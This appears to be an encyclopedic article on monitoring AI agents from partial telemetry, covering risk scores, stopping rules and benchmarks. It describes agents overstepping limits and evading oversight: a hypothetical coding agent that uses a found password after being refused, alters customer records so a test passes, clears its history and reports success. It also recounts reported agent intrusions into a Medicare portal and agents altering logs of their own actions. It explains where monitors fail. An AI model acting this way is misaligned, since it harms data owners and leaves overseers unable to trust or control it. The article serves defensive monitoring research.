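# Early detection of anomalous AI behaviour from partial telemetry

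## Raising an alarm before a run is over

Early detection of anomalous AI behaviour means judging from an unfinished record whether an AI system is going wrong, and raising an alarm while somebody can still act on it. The system may be an agent (a language model that carries out a task by running commands, opening files and browsing websites), a chatbot halfway through an answer, or a model still in training. Telemetry is the record a system produces as it runs: text, tool calls and their results, internal activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output) or training curves. A run is one complete agent task, chatbot answer or training job. A monitor is a program that reads a run's telemetry as it grows and, after every step, either raises an alarm or waits.

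An alarm raised early in a run is based on little evidence and will sometimes interrupt a system that was doing nothing wrong, but waiting for good evidence may delay the alarm until after the damage is done.

### A coding agent on a 20-step task

In a hypothetical example, a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in its billing program. The agent is allowed to search the computer it works on, edit the code, run the tests and release the fixed version, but it needs permission to enter the live customer database. The run takes 20 steps.

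| Step | What the agent does |
| --- | --- |
| 1–3 | Reads the bug report, opens the code, runs the tests; one test fails |
| 4–6 | Edits the code; the test still fails, because it needs a table from the live database |
| 7 | Asks for access to the database; the access system refuses |
| 8 | Searches the computer for configuration files |
| 9 | Finds an engineer's saved password and logs in to the database with it |
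| 10–12 | Copies the customer table into its working folder |
| 13–15 | Changes customer records so that the test passes |
| 16–19 | Clears the command history and releases the new code |
| 20 | Reports the bug as fixed |

At step 3 the record contains a bug report, some code and a failing test. Thousands of harmless runs start the same way. An alarm at this point could prevent everything that follows, but nothing in the record supports one, and a monitor that raised an alarm on this evidence would also raise one on nearly every coding task in the company.

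By step 9 there is some evidence for an alarm. How much an alarm can still prevent depends on whether the monitor checks each action before or after it runs. If the monitor only reads the log afterwards, the login has already happened, but the customer data are still intact and nobody has copied them. If it checks each action beforehand, an alarm can block the login. The Indian Express describes a basic monitor of this second kind, outlined by researchers at METR, an AI safety research organisation. A separate AI system reviews each proposed action and, if it flags the action as potentially harmful, pauses the run and passes the case to a human.

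At step 15 the evidence is overwhelming, because the telemetry now shows the login, the copying of the table and the changes to customer records. An alarm could still preserve the command history for investigators and keep the new code from reaching customers. It would be too late to prevent the copying, and someone will have to restore the customer records by hand.

### From telemetry to intervention

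The prefix is the part of the record available to the monitor at a given step. At step 9 of the 20-step example, it is the first nine steps. A run is failing if it contains or ends in the behaviour the monitor exists to catch, and healthy otherwise. A risk score is a number computed from the prefix that is higher when the run seems more likely to be failing. In the example, the score might be 0.02 after step 3, 0.10 after the refusal, 0.35 after the search for configuration files and 0.95 after the login.

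Turning a score into an alarm requires a stopping rule, which determines from the prefix alone whether to give a verdict now or wait. If the rule is to raise an alarm once the score passes 0.9, the alarm comes at step 9. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 moves it to step 8, before the agent has done anything forbidden.

An alarm is useful only if an intervention follows it. The Indian Express lists the usual interventions: blocking a proposed action, pausing the agent, revoking its access to tools, or handing the decision to a person. Raising an alarm within seconds helps very little if it goes to an inbox that somebody opens once a day.

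Telemetry can be partial because the run is unfinished, but also because some events are never recorded or are later removed from the record. METR's researchers noted that an action may never reach the monitor. Chetan Arora, who directs education in software systems and cybersecurity at Monash University's IT faculty, told The Indian Express about a worse case. Investigators of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a US technology company, found that about a fifth of those agents had tried to alter the logs of their actions. Steps 16–19 of the invented run include a mild version of this. A monitor that reads the log live receives the earlier entries before the agent clears them, so watching during the run has a benefit besides a faster response.

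### Counting errors and delays

The onset is the first step at which the bad behaviour occurs, here step 9. The detection delay is the number of steps from the onset to the alarm, so an alarm at step 11 has a delay of two steps. The lead is the number of steps from the alarm to the event it warns of, and it means little unless that event is specified. The alarm at step 11 has a lead of nine steps to the end of the run but no lead to the onset, which has already passed. An alarm at step 8 is an early warning because it has a lead of one step to the onset.

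A monitor's error rate has to be measured over many runs. If the company watches 1,000 healthy runs and the monitor raises an alarm at any point in 30 of them, its false-alarm rate is 3%. A 20-step run gives the monitor 20 chances to be wrong, so a rule that wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of healthy steps will interrupt about 18% of healthy 20-step runs if its errors are independent.

Recall is the share of failing runs in which the monitor raises an alarm at any step. If it raises an alarm in 40 of 50 failing runs, recall is 80%. An alarm at step 20 counts as much as one at step 9, so a monitor can have excellent recall even if its alarms come too late to prevent the failures.

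To choose the threshold, the company needs runs whose outcomes it already knows. It sets some runs aside as a calibration set, has people label each one as failing or healthy, and tests thresholds on them. It keeps these runs out of the risk score's training data because a score usually looks better on runs it was trained on than on new ones.

### What waiting buys

Later steps usually separate failing runs from healthy ones better than early steps do. A cruder monitor might look for a single sign, such as a search for configuration files. By step 8, agents have made such a search in 40 of the 50 failing runs, but also in 50 of the 1,000 healthy ones, where the reasons are innocent. An alarm on the search would come one step before the onset, but it would miss ten failing runs and interrupt 5% of the healthy ones. By step 9, agents have logged in with somebody else's password in all 50 failing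 runs and in no healthy run. An alarm on the login would make no mistakes, but the breach would already be under way unless the monitor could block the login first.

Real warning signs are rarely so clear, and waiting does not always help. If the next few steps look the same in failing and healthy runs, waiting delays the alarm without providing new evidence. Each extra step also adds another chance of a false alarm.

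Statisticians worked on this trade-off long before there were AI agents. In the 1940s Abraham Wald developed sequential tests, which let an inspector stop sampling as soon as there is enough evidence for a verdict. In 1954 E. S. Page introduced a method for detecting that a process has changed at some unknown time. From the 2000s computer scientists built classifiers that label a time series, such as a heartbeat trace, before it is complete.

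### Three different tasks

People use the word "monitoring" for three tasks that differ in what evidence is available and what an answer is good for.

Judging a finished run means reading all 20 steps and saying whether the agent misbehaved. Speed hardly matters, and no more evidence will arrive. Companies need these judgments for audits and for labelling calibration sets. Detecting a failure under way means noticing, at step 9 or soon after, that the agent has overstepped, before all the harm is done. Warning before the onset means raising the alarm at step 8 or earlier, from signs that are not themselves misbehaviour. Such signs may not exist, and an agent that comes across the password by accident while reading ordinary code shows none beforehand.

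Success at one task is little evidence of success at the others. A classifier that sorts complete transcripts almost perfectly may be relying on the altered records at steps 13–15, which don't exist yet at step 9. Early warnings are also hard to verify, because if the company stops the agent at step 8, nobody finds out whether it would have used the password. Researchers can replay old runs that nobody interrupted and check when the alarm would have been raised, but a replay cannot show what the agent would have done after an intervention.

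### Anomalies and violations

An anomaly is behaviour that differs from the usual record, while a violation is behaviour that breaks a rule or an instruction. The login at step 9 is probably both, but behaviour can be one without the other. An agent that runs the test suite 200 times in a row is behaving oddly but breaking no rule. If engineers at the company leave passwords lying about and agents regularly use them, the login will resemble many earlier runs, and a monitor that has learned only what is usual will give it a low anomaly score even if it breaks a rule.

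Detecting violations requires rules to check against, and companies often have none in writing. Arora told The Indian Express that organisations deploy agents without specifying what the agents may do, so their monitors compare behaviour with a vague sense of good conduct. He also described agents that slowly acquire more tools and access than anyone approved, with no single step that looks unusual. The Hugging Face attack was even harder to detect because roughly 700 agents took part and, in Arora's account, none of them looked suspicious individually. A monitor that scores one run at a time would have found little, whether it was looking for unusual behaviour or, depending on how the rules were written, for violations.

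### The Medicare portal, June 2026

In one documented case, OpenAI did only the slowest of the three tasks. In June 2026 it was running an internal model without the usual safeguards of its public models. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* reports that the model was assigned to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. It was supposed to get the answer from public statistics.

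Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian eastern time, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. (Reports that give 18 June are probably using American time.) OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, by email that the model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files, and created a small test file.

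The harm seems to have been slight. In Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patient records, and the defence minister says the portal holds only aggregated data. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI accepts that its models were not authorised to do what they did, and apologises.

The timing was much worse. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, in a retrospective review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, and staff there first looked at the message about 36 hours after it arrived. The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports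 that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email.

A better monitor could have shortened the 54 days, but not the 29 that people spent deciding whom to tell and when. In November, the Australian government accepted a review's recommendations, which include mandatory reporting of such incidents. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026), the announcement does not define what counts as a model out of control, so the question of the written rule remains open.

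Arora thinks there was a warning sign before the break-in. He told The Indian Express that it should count as a red flag when an agent is denied access and then tries a different way, and in this run the refusal came before the intrusion. The rule is attractive as an early warning, but agents routinely run into dead links and permission errors, and trying another source is often what their users want. Arora gives no figure for how many healthy runs contain a refusal followed by another attempt, so the rule's false-alarm rate is unknown.

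Kwon told the October hearing that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests and raises an alarm if they interact with the internet in a way they should not. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he said this allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* dates a New South Wales intrusion, disclosed a few days before the hearing, to June. If this is the same case, the 48 hours ran from when OpenAI discovered the hack, more than three months after it happened.

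## Turning a partial record into a risk score

A risk score is based on a partial record because the run is unfinished and some channels are hidden. The missing steps can be recorded as they happen, but hidden channels, such as reasoning that the agent's supplier keeps confidential, remain unavailable however long the run continues.

Suppose the billing agent had written in its reasoning, right after the refusal at step 7, that it would now look for somebody else's password. A monitor that reads the reasoning could raise an alarm two steps before the login. If the monitor read only tool calls, its evidence before the login would be a refused request followed by a search for configuration files, which is also common in ordinary debugging.

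### Working from tool calls alone

*TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for companies that cannot obtain an agent's prompts or reasoning. The monitor uses the log of a gateway, a network component between the agent and its tools that records the input, output and order of every call.

The running example in TraceAegis is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. When a patient reports ankle pain and psychological discomfort, the agent looks up symptom keywords, analyses the description, and then calls the orthopaedics and psychiatry tools in either order. TraceAegis uses past normal runs to work out which tools an agent may swap and which must come before others. A new run fails the structural check if the agent calls orthopaedics before it has looked up any symptoms. If the order is acceptable, a semantic check tests whether the calls make sense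 together. An agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails this second check, even if earlier agents made the same calls in the same order.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on a healthcare agent and a corporate procurement agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal behaviours for each. They report F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, and precision is the share of alarms that are correct. These scores are high for so little telemetry, but the abnormal runs in the benchmark have either calls in the wrong order or a sequence that doesn't make sense, which are the two things the checks look for. An agent that made sensible-looking calls in the usual order for a bad reason would probably pass. F1 also doesn't measure how early in a run the violation was detected.

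Another weakness of the profile of normal behaviour is that, by design, new runs can add relations between tools but never remove them. If the history includes an attack mistaken for a normal run, the attack's pattern stays in the profile.

### Failures that leave no trace

No risk score can distinguish failing runs from healthy ones if the record contains no evidence of the difference. Suppose that, up to step 8, failing and healthy runs produce the same records with the same frequencies. An alarm rule depends only on the record, so it raises alarms equally often in both groups, and its recall by step 8 equals its false-alarm rate regardless of the model's size or the amount of training data.

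More often, evidence has appeared in some failing runs and not in others. Let π be the share of failing runs with visible evidence by a given step, and suppose the rest look exactly like healthy runs. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of α by that step can then reach a recall of at most

π + (1 − π)α.

If the partial record contains evidence of failure in 60% of failing runs and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the monitor can detect at most 62% of failing runs. Two of those percentage points come from chance alarms on the 40% of failing runs without evidence. The limit rises as the run goes on, and it may also rise if the company gives the monitor another telemetry channel.

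### Five kinds of score

Below that limit, scores differ in what they read, what they cost after every step, and what labels their builders need.

| Kind of score | What it reads | Cost per step | Labels for training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from normal logs | Usually tool names and statuses | Very small | Healthy runs only |
| Learned sequence model | Records of each step | One update of a small network | Final outcomes of many runs |
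| Language-model judge | The whole prefix, as text | One model call on an ever longer prefix | None |
| Probe on activations | A model's internal activations | Very small if the activations already exist | Failing and healthy examples |
| Step verifier | Reasoning, actions and results | One call to a specially trained model | The first wrong step |

A score based on distance from normal logs measures only how unusual a run is, but it needs no examples of failure, which is a great advantage when failures are rare. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested three such scores that other researchers had developed to find anomalies in logs. DeepLog predicts the next event from the last few and gives a high score if the actual event had a low predicted probability. LogBERT does the same for events hidden at random within the record. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses the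 counts of each type of event and measures how badly the compressed version reproduces the original counts.

A sequence model trained on past runs with known outcomes estimates the risk of failure directly. It updates a fixed-size summary of the run after each step, so processing step 500 takes no more computation than processing step 5.

A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted in plain language to estimate how likely the run is to go wrong. It is the easiest scoring method to set up and often the most expensive to run.

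A probe is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that takes a model's activations as input. Researchers have used probes to look for deception and to warn of repetitive loops. A probe on the agent's own model adds almost no computation, since the activations have already been computed, but it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models rarely have. A probe can also be used on a different model that is given a description of the agent's actions. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether models can foresee unethical conduct, includes a probe of this kind on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. This takes only slightly less computation than using the same model as a judge.

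A step verifier checks the agent's individual steps and identifies the first mistake. This is more useful to an operator than a risk score alone, because the agent can go back to the step before the mistake and try again. However, the labels a step verifier needs are hard to get.

### Labelling a prefix when only the ending is known

A company usually knows how each past run ended but seldom knows where it went wrong. A score that must work on prefixes needs labels for prefixes, which Huang and colleagues derive from the run's final outcome and a warning horizon H. In a run of T steps, the prefix at step t is positive if the run failed and T − t ≤ H, meaning that the run ended in failure within H further steps. Every prefix of a successful run is negative.

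In a failed run of 20 steps with H = 3, the prefixes at steps 17 to 20 are positive and the first 16 are negative. There are H + 1 positive prefixes because the completed run counts as one. With H = ∞, a prefix is positive if the run ever fails, so all 20 are positive.

Suppose the company counts the billing run as a failure. The labels then look like this:

| Labelling rule | Positive prefixes | Label at step 9, the login |
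| --- | --- | --- |
| H = 3 | 17–20 | Negative |
| H = ∞ | 1–20 | Positive |
| From the first wrong step on | 9–20 | Positive |

With H = 3, the labels mark the stolen password and the copied customer table as signs of safety, because more than three steps of the run remain. A score can also do well on this label partly by detecting that a run is about to end, which is different from detecting trouble.

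With H = ∞, the prefix at step 1 is labelled positive even though it contains only a bug report. But thousands of healthy runs start with similar reports and get negative labels, so a well-trained score at step 1 should settle near the overall failure rate for such runs. The early labels are noisy, however, and averaging out the noise takes many runs.

Neither horizon helps if the run's outcome is recorded incorrectly. An automatic check that tested only whether the billing bug was fixed would pass the run, and all 20 prefixes would then be labelled negative under either horizon.

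In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by inserting the errors themselves. They take good runs from an existing collection, add an error at a chosen step, and have a language model write a continuation consistent with it, so they know the first wrong step without paying anyone to find it. The errors include faulty reasoning, wrong tool calls, pointless loops, and carrying on with a task that is impossible or already finished. The dataset has 63,484 runs, half normal and half anomalous. Human reviewers checked 500 samples and agreed with the position of the error 94.5% of the time.

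Their verifier, TrajAD, is a small open model (Qwen3-4B) fine-tuned on this data. Its F1 score, averaged over the normal and anomalous classes, was 81.8%, against 70.4% for the best model without the extra training. The gap was much larger for locating the error, at 53.8% against 9.1% or less. To count as correct, a model had to name the exact step and give a roughly accurate description of the error. Liu and colleagues added the second condition because models could reach about 71.5% by naming the right step without identifying what was wrong. One likely reason is that the researchers preferred to insert errors in the middle of runs, which makes the position easier to guess.

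The verifier's ability partly carries over to new kinds of task. The researchers left all runs in which an agent acts in a simulated physical environment out of training, then tested the verifier on those runs alone. Detection barely changed (83.1%, against 83.8% with full training), but accuracy in locating the error fell from 52.5% to 38.3%. It is less clear how well the ability to find inserted errors carries over to the mistakes agents make on their own, which may build up over several steps without a clear first error.

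### How PrefixGuard works

PrefixGuard uses only final outcomes, and it combines a risk score with a simplified map of the run that people can inspect afterwards.

After each step, a parser sorts the raw log entry into fields such as action, tool, arguments, result and status. A language model writes the parser once, from training runs, and the monitor makes no further language-model calls. The monitor then turns the fields into a list of word weights, with low weights for words that occur everywhere.

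Next, a small network estimates the probability that the step belongs to each event category, for example 80% for one and 20% for another. The network learns these categories together with the risk score, so it groups steps by what they imply about failure, and two different actions can share a category.

A gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is a small neural network with a memory, combines the new event with the history:

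h_t = GRU(a_t, h_{t−1}), r_t = σ(w·h_t + b).

Here a_t is the set of event probabilities at step t, h_t is the updated memory and r_t is the risk score. The weights w and b are learned in training, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. Because of the memory, the same event can carry different risks in different runs. For example, a fifth failed repair in a row may indicate much more risk than a single failure. Training moves r_t towards the prefix label at every step and gives each run equal weight, regardless of length.

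The alarm goes off when r_t first reaches a threshold. Huang and colleagues take the highest score from each successful calibration run and set the threshold so that about 90% of those runs never reach it. The nominal false-alarm rate for successful runs is therefore 10%.

For diagnosis, a finite-state model replaces the GRU. It consists of numbered states, each with a fixed risk, and a table that gives the next state for every event. The model starts as a tree of all the event histories in the training data, and branches with similar risks are then merged. Two branches with n and m prefixes may merge if their failure rates differ by no more than about 1.36 × (1/√n + 1/√m) and the same holds after every event they share. With 400 prefixes in each branch, the permitted difference is about 14 percentage points.

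The finished models average between 5.0 and 32.3 states, few enough for a person to read. In one example, two agents try to restore picture messaging on a customer's phone. They follow the same path through the diagnosis and a data refill. One agent then checks the network settings and restores the service. The other calls an unavailable tool, repeats earlier repairs while the phone remains on a 2G network, and hands the case over unresolved at step 20. PrefixGuard raises an alarm at step 13, and the path of states shows this second agent returning to the same high-risk state after further repairs.

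The finite-state models keep 90.9% of the GRU's ranking quality on average, but they can be useless as alarms. On WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks, 11% to 46% of successful calibration runs reached the highest-risk state. Raising an alarm in that state would have exceeded the 10% false-alarm limit, so the calibrated threshold excluded it and the models never raised an alarm.

### How well PrefixGuard predicts failure

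Huang and colleagues tested PrefixGuard on four benchmarks, with several horizons for each. Their main measure is AUPRC, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the threshold varies. A perfect ranking of prefixes scores 1, and a random one scores the share of prefixes that are positive. The strongest baseline was an LSTM, another small network with memory, which reads only the name of each tool and its status. Averaged over horizons, PrefixGuard beat it by 12.0 percentage points on TerminalBench, the smallest gain, and by 21.9 on WebArena, the largest. The results for H = 3 are:

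| | WebArena | τ²-Bench | SkillsBench | TerminalBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's task | Browsing | Customer service | Coding | Command line |
| Runs | 6,047 | 10,832 | 10,951 | 34,397 |
| Mean steps per run | 9.3 | 15.5 | 32.4 | 36.9 |
| AUPRC, random ranking | .298 | .087 | .087 | .070 |
| AUPRC, language-model judge | .450 | .396 | .080 | .107 |
| AUPRC, LSTM | .483 | .618 | .468 | .489 |
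| AUPRC, PrefixGuard | .836 | .699 | .591 | .556 |
| PrefixGuard's recall | 51.4% | 99.7% | 74.1% | 96.4% |
| PrefixGuard's lead | .035 | .165 | .059 | .224 |

At a nominal 10% false-alarm rate, PrefixGuard's recall, averaged over horizons, ranges from 56.1% on WebArena to 93.0% on τ²-Bench. The τ²-Bench figure is high partly because the actual false-alarm rate there exceeded 10%, ranging from 10.8% to 13.1% depending on the horizon.

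Lead is the fraction of the run remaining when the alarm goes off, averaged over all failed runs, with a missed run counting as zero. PrefixGuard's leads, again averaged over horizons, are .15 to .39, compared with .03 to .12 for the baselines. In a 20-step run, that is an average lead of about 3 to 8 steps, compared with 1 or 2. On three of the benchmarks, PCA raised an alarm in every failed run while staying within the budget, but its leads there were only .04 to .08, which left almost no time to act.

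WebArena's average lead reaches .15 only because the H = ∞ model has a lead of .401. Its finite-horizon models have leads of .035 to .095. A long horizon can also lower recall. On τ²-Bench, going from H = 3 to H = ∞ raises the lead from .165 to .553 but reduces recall from 99.7% to 87.8%. All these leads are measured to the end of the run, not to the onset.

The judge in the table is DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which estimated the risk with no examples to learn from. On SkillsBench it did no better than chance. The comparison slightly favours PrefixGuard, because the H = 3 question depends on when a run will end, and PrefixGuard could learn from thousands of past runs how long these tasks take. Every task in the test set also occurs in the training set, so the results show that PrefixGuard can predict failure on familiar tasks, but its performance on new ones is unknown.

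The gains do not come from the event categories. A GRU that receives the word weights directly, without any categories, scores 0.4 to 2.4 points higher on average, so the categories lower the score slightly but make the finite-state model possible. Huang and colleagues attribute the gains to a network with memory that trains on outcomes and reads full step records. The memory seems to matter less than the records. A network that averages the word weights of all steps so far, ignoring their order, equals or beats PrefixGuard in 15 of the 24 combinations of benchmark and horizon. Memory helps mainly at short horizons on WebArena and SkillsBench.

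An earlier version of the paper, from May 2026, reported which fields matter most for detection. Removing the results of the agent's actions lowered AUPRC on WebArena by .204, while removing tool names lowered it by only .005. On TerminalBench, the status field mattered most. A company with access to only some of the telemetry would benefit from running a similar test before deciding what to log.

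The May version also derived a ceiling on AUPRC. If some positive prefixes contain no visible evidence, even an ideal monitor can only rank them at random among the negative ones, so the ceiling depends on the share of positive prefixes with visible evidence and on how common positive prefixes are. By this reasoning, PrefixGuard's May AUPRC of .900 on WebArena required visible evidence in at least 77.6% of positive prefixes, and its .557 on TerminalBench required at least 47.8%. The September version no longer lists the ceiling among its contributions.

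In May, Huang and colleagues judged WebArena unfit for alarms with few false positives. The monitor had an AUPRC of .900, but it caught only 28.7% of failed runs at the 10% budget, and it caught fewer than 1% before the last few steps. The high AUPRC was misleading partly because 92% of the runs failed, which made positive prefixes common. For September, they added 1,622 runs by newer agents, which raised the success rate from 7.9% to 22.4%. Recall at H = 3 is now 51.4%, but the lead rose only from .026 to .035, so the May judgment still looks right for short horizons.

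The LSTM baseline's score on τ²-Bench at H = 3 also changed, rising from .231 in May to .618 in September. PrefixGuard stayed at about .70, so its lead shrank from 46 points to 8. The September comparison is the more reliable one, and it makes a simple score based on tool names and statuses look much more competitive.

In all these results, "failure" means that the agent did not complete its task, but an agent can complete a task by breaking the rules. Huang and colleagues checked five tool-use rules in the retail part of τ²-Bench and found violations in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark had passed. A monitor trained only on outcomes would treat those 21 runs as healthy.

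### Foreseeing misconduct from innocent-looking steps

*PreAct-Bench* tests for misconduct directly, using 1,000 short runs in ethical and unethical versions of the same tasks, from academia, law, cybersecurity, politics and daily life. In the unethical version the agent has a hidden objective, and the researchers cut the run off just before the first openly unethical act. In one case the agent is supposed to organise PhD admissions, but its hidden objective is to reserve places for applicants with ties to particular professors. It publishes the criteria, revises the scoring weights and discusses which applicants suit which professors. Each step is defensible alone, so the evidence of misconduct has to come from the steps taken together.

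GPT-5-mini wrote the runs. The researchers then replaced giveaway phrases such as "frame as" with neutral ones. They also had another model rate how closely each step served the hidden objective, and the ratings for unethical runs were about twice those for ethical ones. So the unethical runs contain detectable signs of the hidden objective, at least for a reader who already knows what it is.

The main measure is F1 on the full prefix:

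| Who or what judges the prefix | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Human annotators | .907 |
| GPT-5-mini (also wrote the runs) | .852 |
| Gemma3-27B | .839 |
| GPT-5.4 | .815 |
| Probe on Llama-3.3-70B | .774 |
| GPT-4o | .613 |
| Qwen3Guard, three sizes | .175–.261 |

Half the runs are unethical, so a judge that flags everything has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of .667. Two of the smallest models score almost exactly that in every domain, which suggests they flag nearly everything. GPT-4o does worse. The Qwen3Guard models, which their makers trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers, miss most of the unethical runs because nothing openly harmful has happened yet.

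Reasoning before answering made most of the Qwen3 models worse. The largest model's F1 fell from .796 to .588. In the missed cases, the researchers found that the models often trusted a procedure because it looked official, or judged each step separately and overlooked the pattern. Some of the drop may come from the models being more cautious about accusing anyone. With reasoning on, the 8-billion-parameter model missed more unethical runs but raised far fewer false alarms, and the likelihoods from both Qwen3 models in that comparison moved closer to human ratings. A different threshold might recover some of the lost F1.

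The researchers also scored judges on the first 40%, 60% and 80% of the innocent steps, and F1 rose with prefix length in every domain. Judges did worse on runs whose individual steps looked more innocent, so they seem to rely on suspicious details in single steps more than the benchmark's designers intended.

The human score is probably too high, because the researchers discarded the results of some annotators with an F1 below 0.3. It also covers only 200 of the 1,000 runs, and agreement among the remaining annotators was moderate (a Krippendorff's α of .46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The models' scores may be too low for newer models, since European data-protection rules kept the researchers from testing anything more advanced than GPT-5.4. All the runs are synthetic and only 5 to 10 steps long, whereas a real agent might spread the same preparations over hundreds of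 ordinary actions.

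## Deciding when the score is high enough to stop

PrefixGuard raises an alarm the first time its risk score reaches a threshold. This is the simplest stopping rule, but a single misleading step can trigger it. Computer scientists have developed many alternatives for early classification of time series, the task of labelling a series of measurements, such as a heartbeat trace, before it is complete. Most programs for this task combine a stopping rule with a classifier, which computes a probability for each class after every measurement. In monitoring, the classes are "failing" and "healthy", and the probability of "failing" is the risk score.

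### Three rules on one run

Suppose a monitor computes the following risk scores during a six-step run.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk score | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Threshold of 0.8 | wait | wait | alarm | | | |
| Two scores in a row of at least 0.7 | wait | wait | wait | wait | wait | alarm |
| Cost rule with a threshold of 0.2 | wait | alarm | | | | |

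The threshold of 0.8 fires at step 3. The rule that requires two high scores in a row does not fire on the 0.82, because the next score is 0.40. It fires at step 6. The cost rule fires at step 2, because its threshold is based on treating a missed failing run as four times as bad as a false alarm.

If the agent copies a customer table at step 4, the 0.8 threshold warns one step early, while the two-in-a-row rule warns two steps late. But in a healthy run whose score peaked at 0.82 and then stayed at 0.40, only the two-in-a-row rule would avoid a false alarm.

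### Measuring confidence

In early classification, the plain threshold applies to p₁, the probability of the most likely class. The program stops as soon as p₁ reaches a value chosen using labelled series. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024) remark in their survey and benchmark, *Early Classification of Time Series*, that the idea is so obvious that, to their knowledge, nobody has published it as an original method.

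A rule that Mori and colleagues published in 2017 stops when

γ₁p₁ + γ₂p₂ + γ₃(t/T) > 0.

Here p₂ is the margin between the two most likely classes, and t/T is the fraction of the series seen so far. A search over the training data sets the three weights, each between −1 and 1. With only two classes, the margin adds no information, because p₂ = 2p₁ − 1. For example, weights of −0.8, 0.9 and 0.3 reduce the rule to p₁ > 0.9 − 0.3(t/T). So for a monitor, Mori's rule is a threshold that changes during the run. With these weights, it falls from 0.885 at the first step of a 20-step run to 0.6 at the last.

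TEASER, from 2020, waits for several verdicts that agree. Akasiadis, Kladis and colleagues (2022), in *Early Time-Series Classification Algorithms*, describe how it works:

1. After each fixed portion of the series, a classifier predicts a class.
2. A second model, which has learned what correct predictions look like at that length, accepts or rejects the prediction.
3. TEASER announces the class once it has accepted the same one v times in a row.

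TEASER uses the value of v, from 1 to 5, that best balances accuracy and earliness on the training data. If no prediction has passed the test by the end of the series, TEASER outputs its last one.

ECEC, from 2019, combines all the verdicts so far into one confidence value:

C_t = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…(1 − q_t).

Each q_k is the probability, estimated from training data, that the currently predicted class is the true one, given the classifier's prediction at step k. Two "failing" verdicts with values of 0.6 and 0.7 give a confidence of 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.88. The formula treats the verdicts as independent, although each is based on a prefix that contains the previous one. No earlier verdict can lower the confidence, which gives odd results in long runs. Suppose ten "healthy" verdicts, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, come before a single "failing" verdict with a value of 0.6. The confidence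 in "failing" is then 0.86, higher than the 0.6 it would be without the healthy verdicts. Likelihood-ratio rules, covered in the next section, let evidence count against a class as well as for it.

To choose its threshold, ECEC tries many candidates on the training data and keeps the one with the lowest value of

α(1 − accuracy) + (1 − α) × earliness.

Earliness is the average fraction of the series read before stopping, so a lower value is better. Suppose one threshold gives 90% accuracy after reading 60% of the series, and another gives 84% after reading 25%. With α = 0.8, their costs are 0.200 and 0.178, so ECEC picks the faster threshold because its cost is lower. With α = 0.9, the costs are 0.150 and 0.169, so it picks the slower one.

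### Pricing the mistakes

A weight like α is hard to choose, since few operators know what a percentage point of accuracy is worth to them. They may have a better idea of what each mistake would cost. Let r be the risk score, C_false the cost of stopping a healthy run and C_miss the cost of leaving a failing run alone. An alarm has an expected cost of (1 − r)C_false, and silence has an expected cost of r × C_miss. The alarm is cheaper when

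r > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/5, the 0.2 used in the table. The rule works only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the prefixes with a score of 0.2 belong to failing runs.

Wu, Der and Keogh (2021) give an example from petrochemical engineering in *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?* Foam in a distillation column costs $1,000 to clean up, and an engineer who gets a warning can prevent it by throttling a valve, which costs $200. They conclude that a warning system breaks even with one true alarm for every five false ones, which matches the formula, since 200/(200 + 1,000) = 1/6. But the engineer has to throttle the valve after true alarms as well. Counting the $200 for every alarm raises the threshold to 200/1,000 = 1/5, or one true alarm for every four false ones. The same applies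 to pausing an agent, because somebody has to review every pause, justified or not.

The cost rule stops agents far too readily when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold is just under 0.01. The billing agent in the first section had a risk score of 0.02 after three harmless steps, so the rule would already have stopped it.

### The value of waiting

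The cost rule compares raising an alarm now with staying silent for the rest of the run, but a monitor can also wait one step and decide then. At step 2 of the table, the risk is 0.35. With C_false = 1 and C_miss = 4, the expected cost is 0.65 for an alarm and 1.40 for staying silent for the rest of the run, so the rule triggers an alarm.

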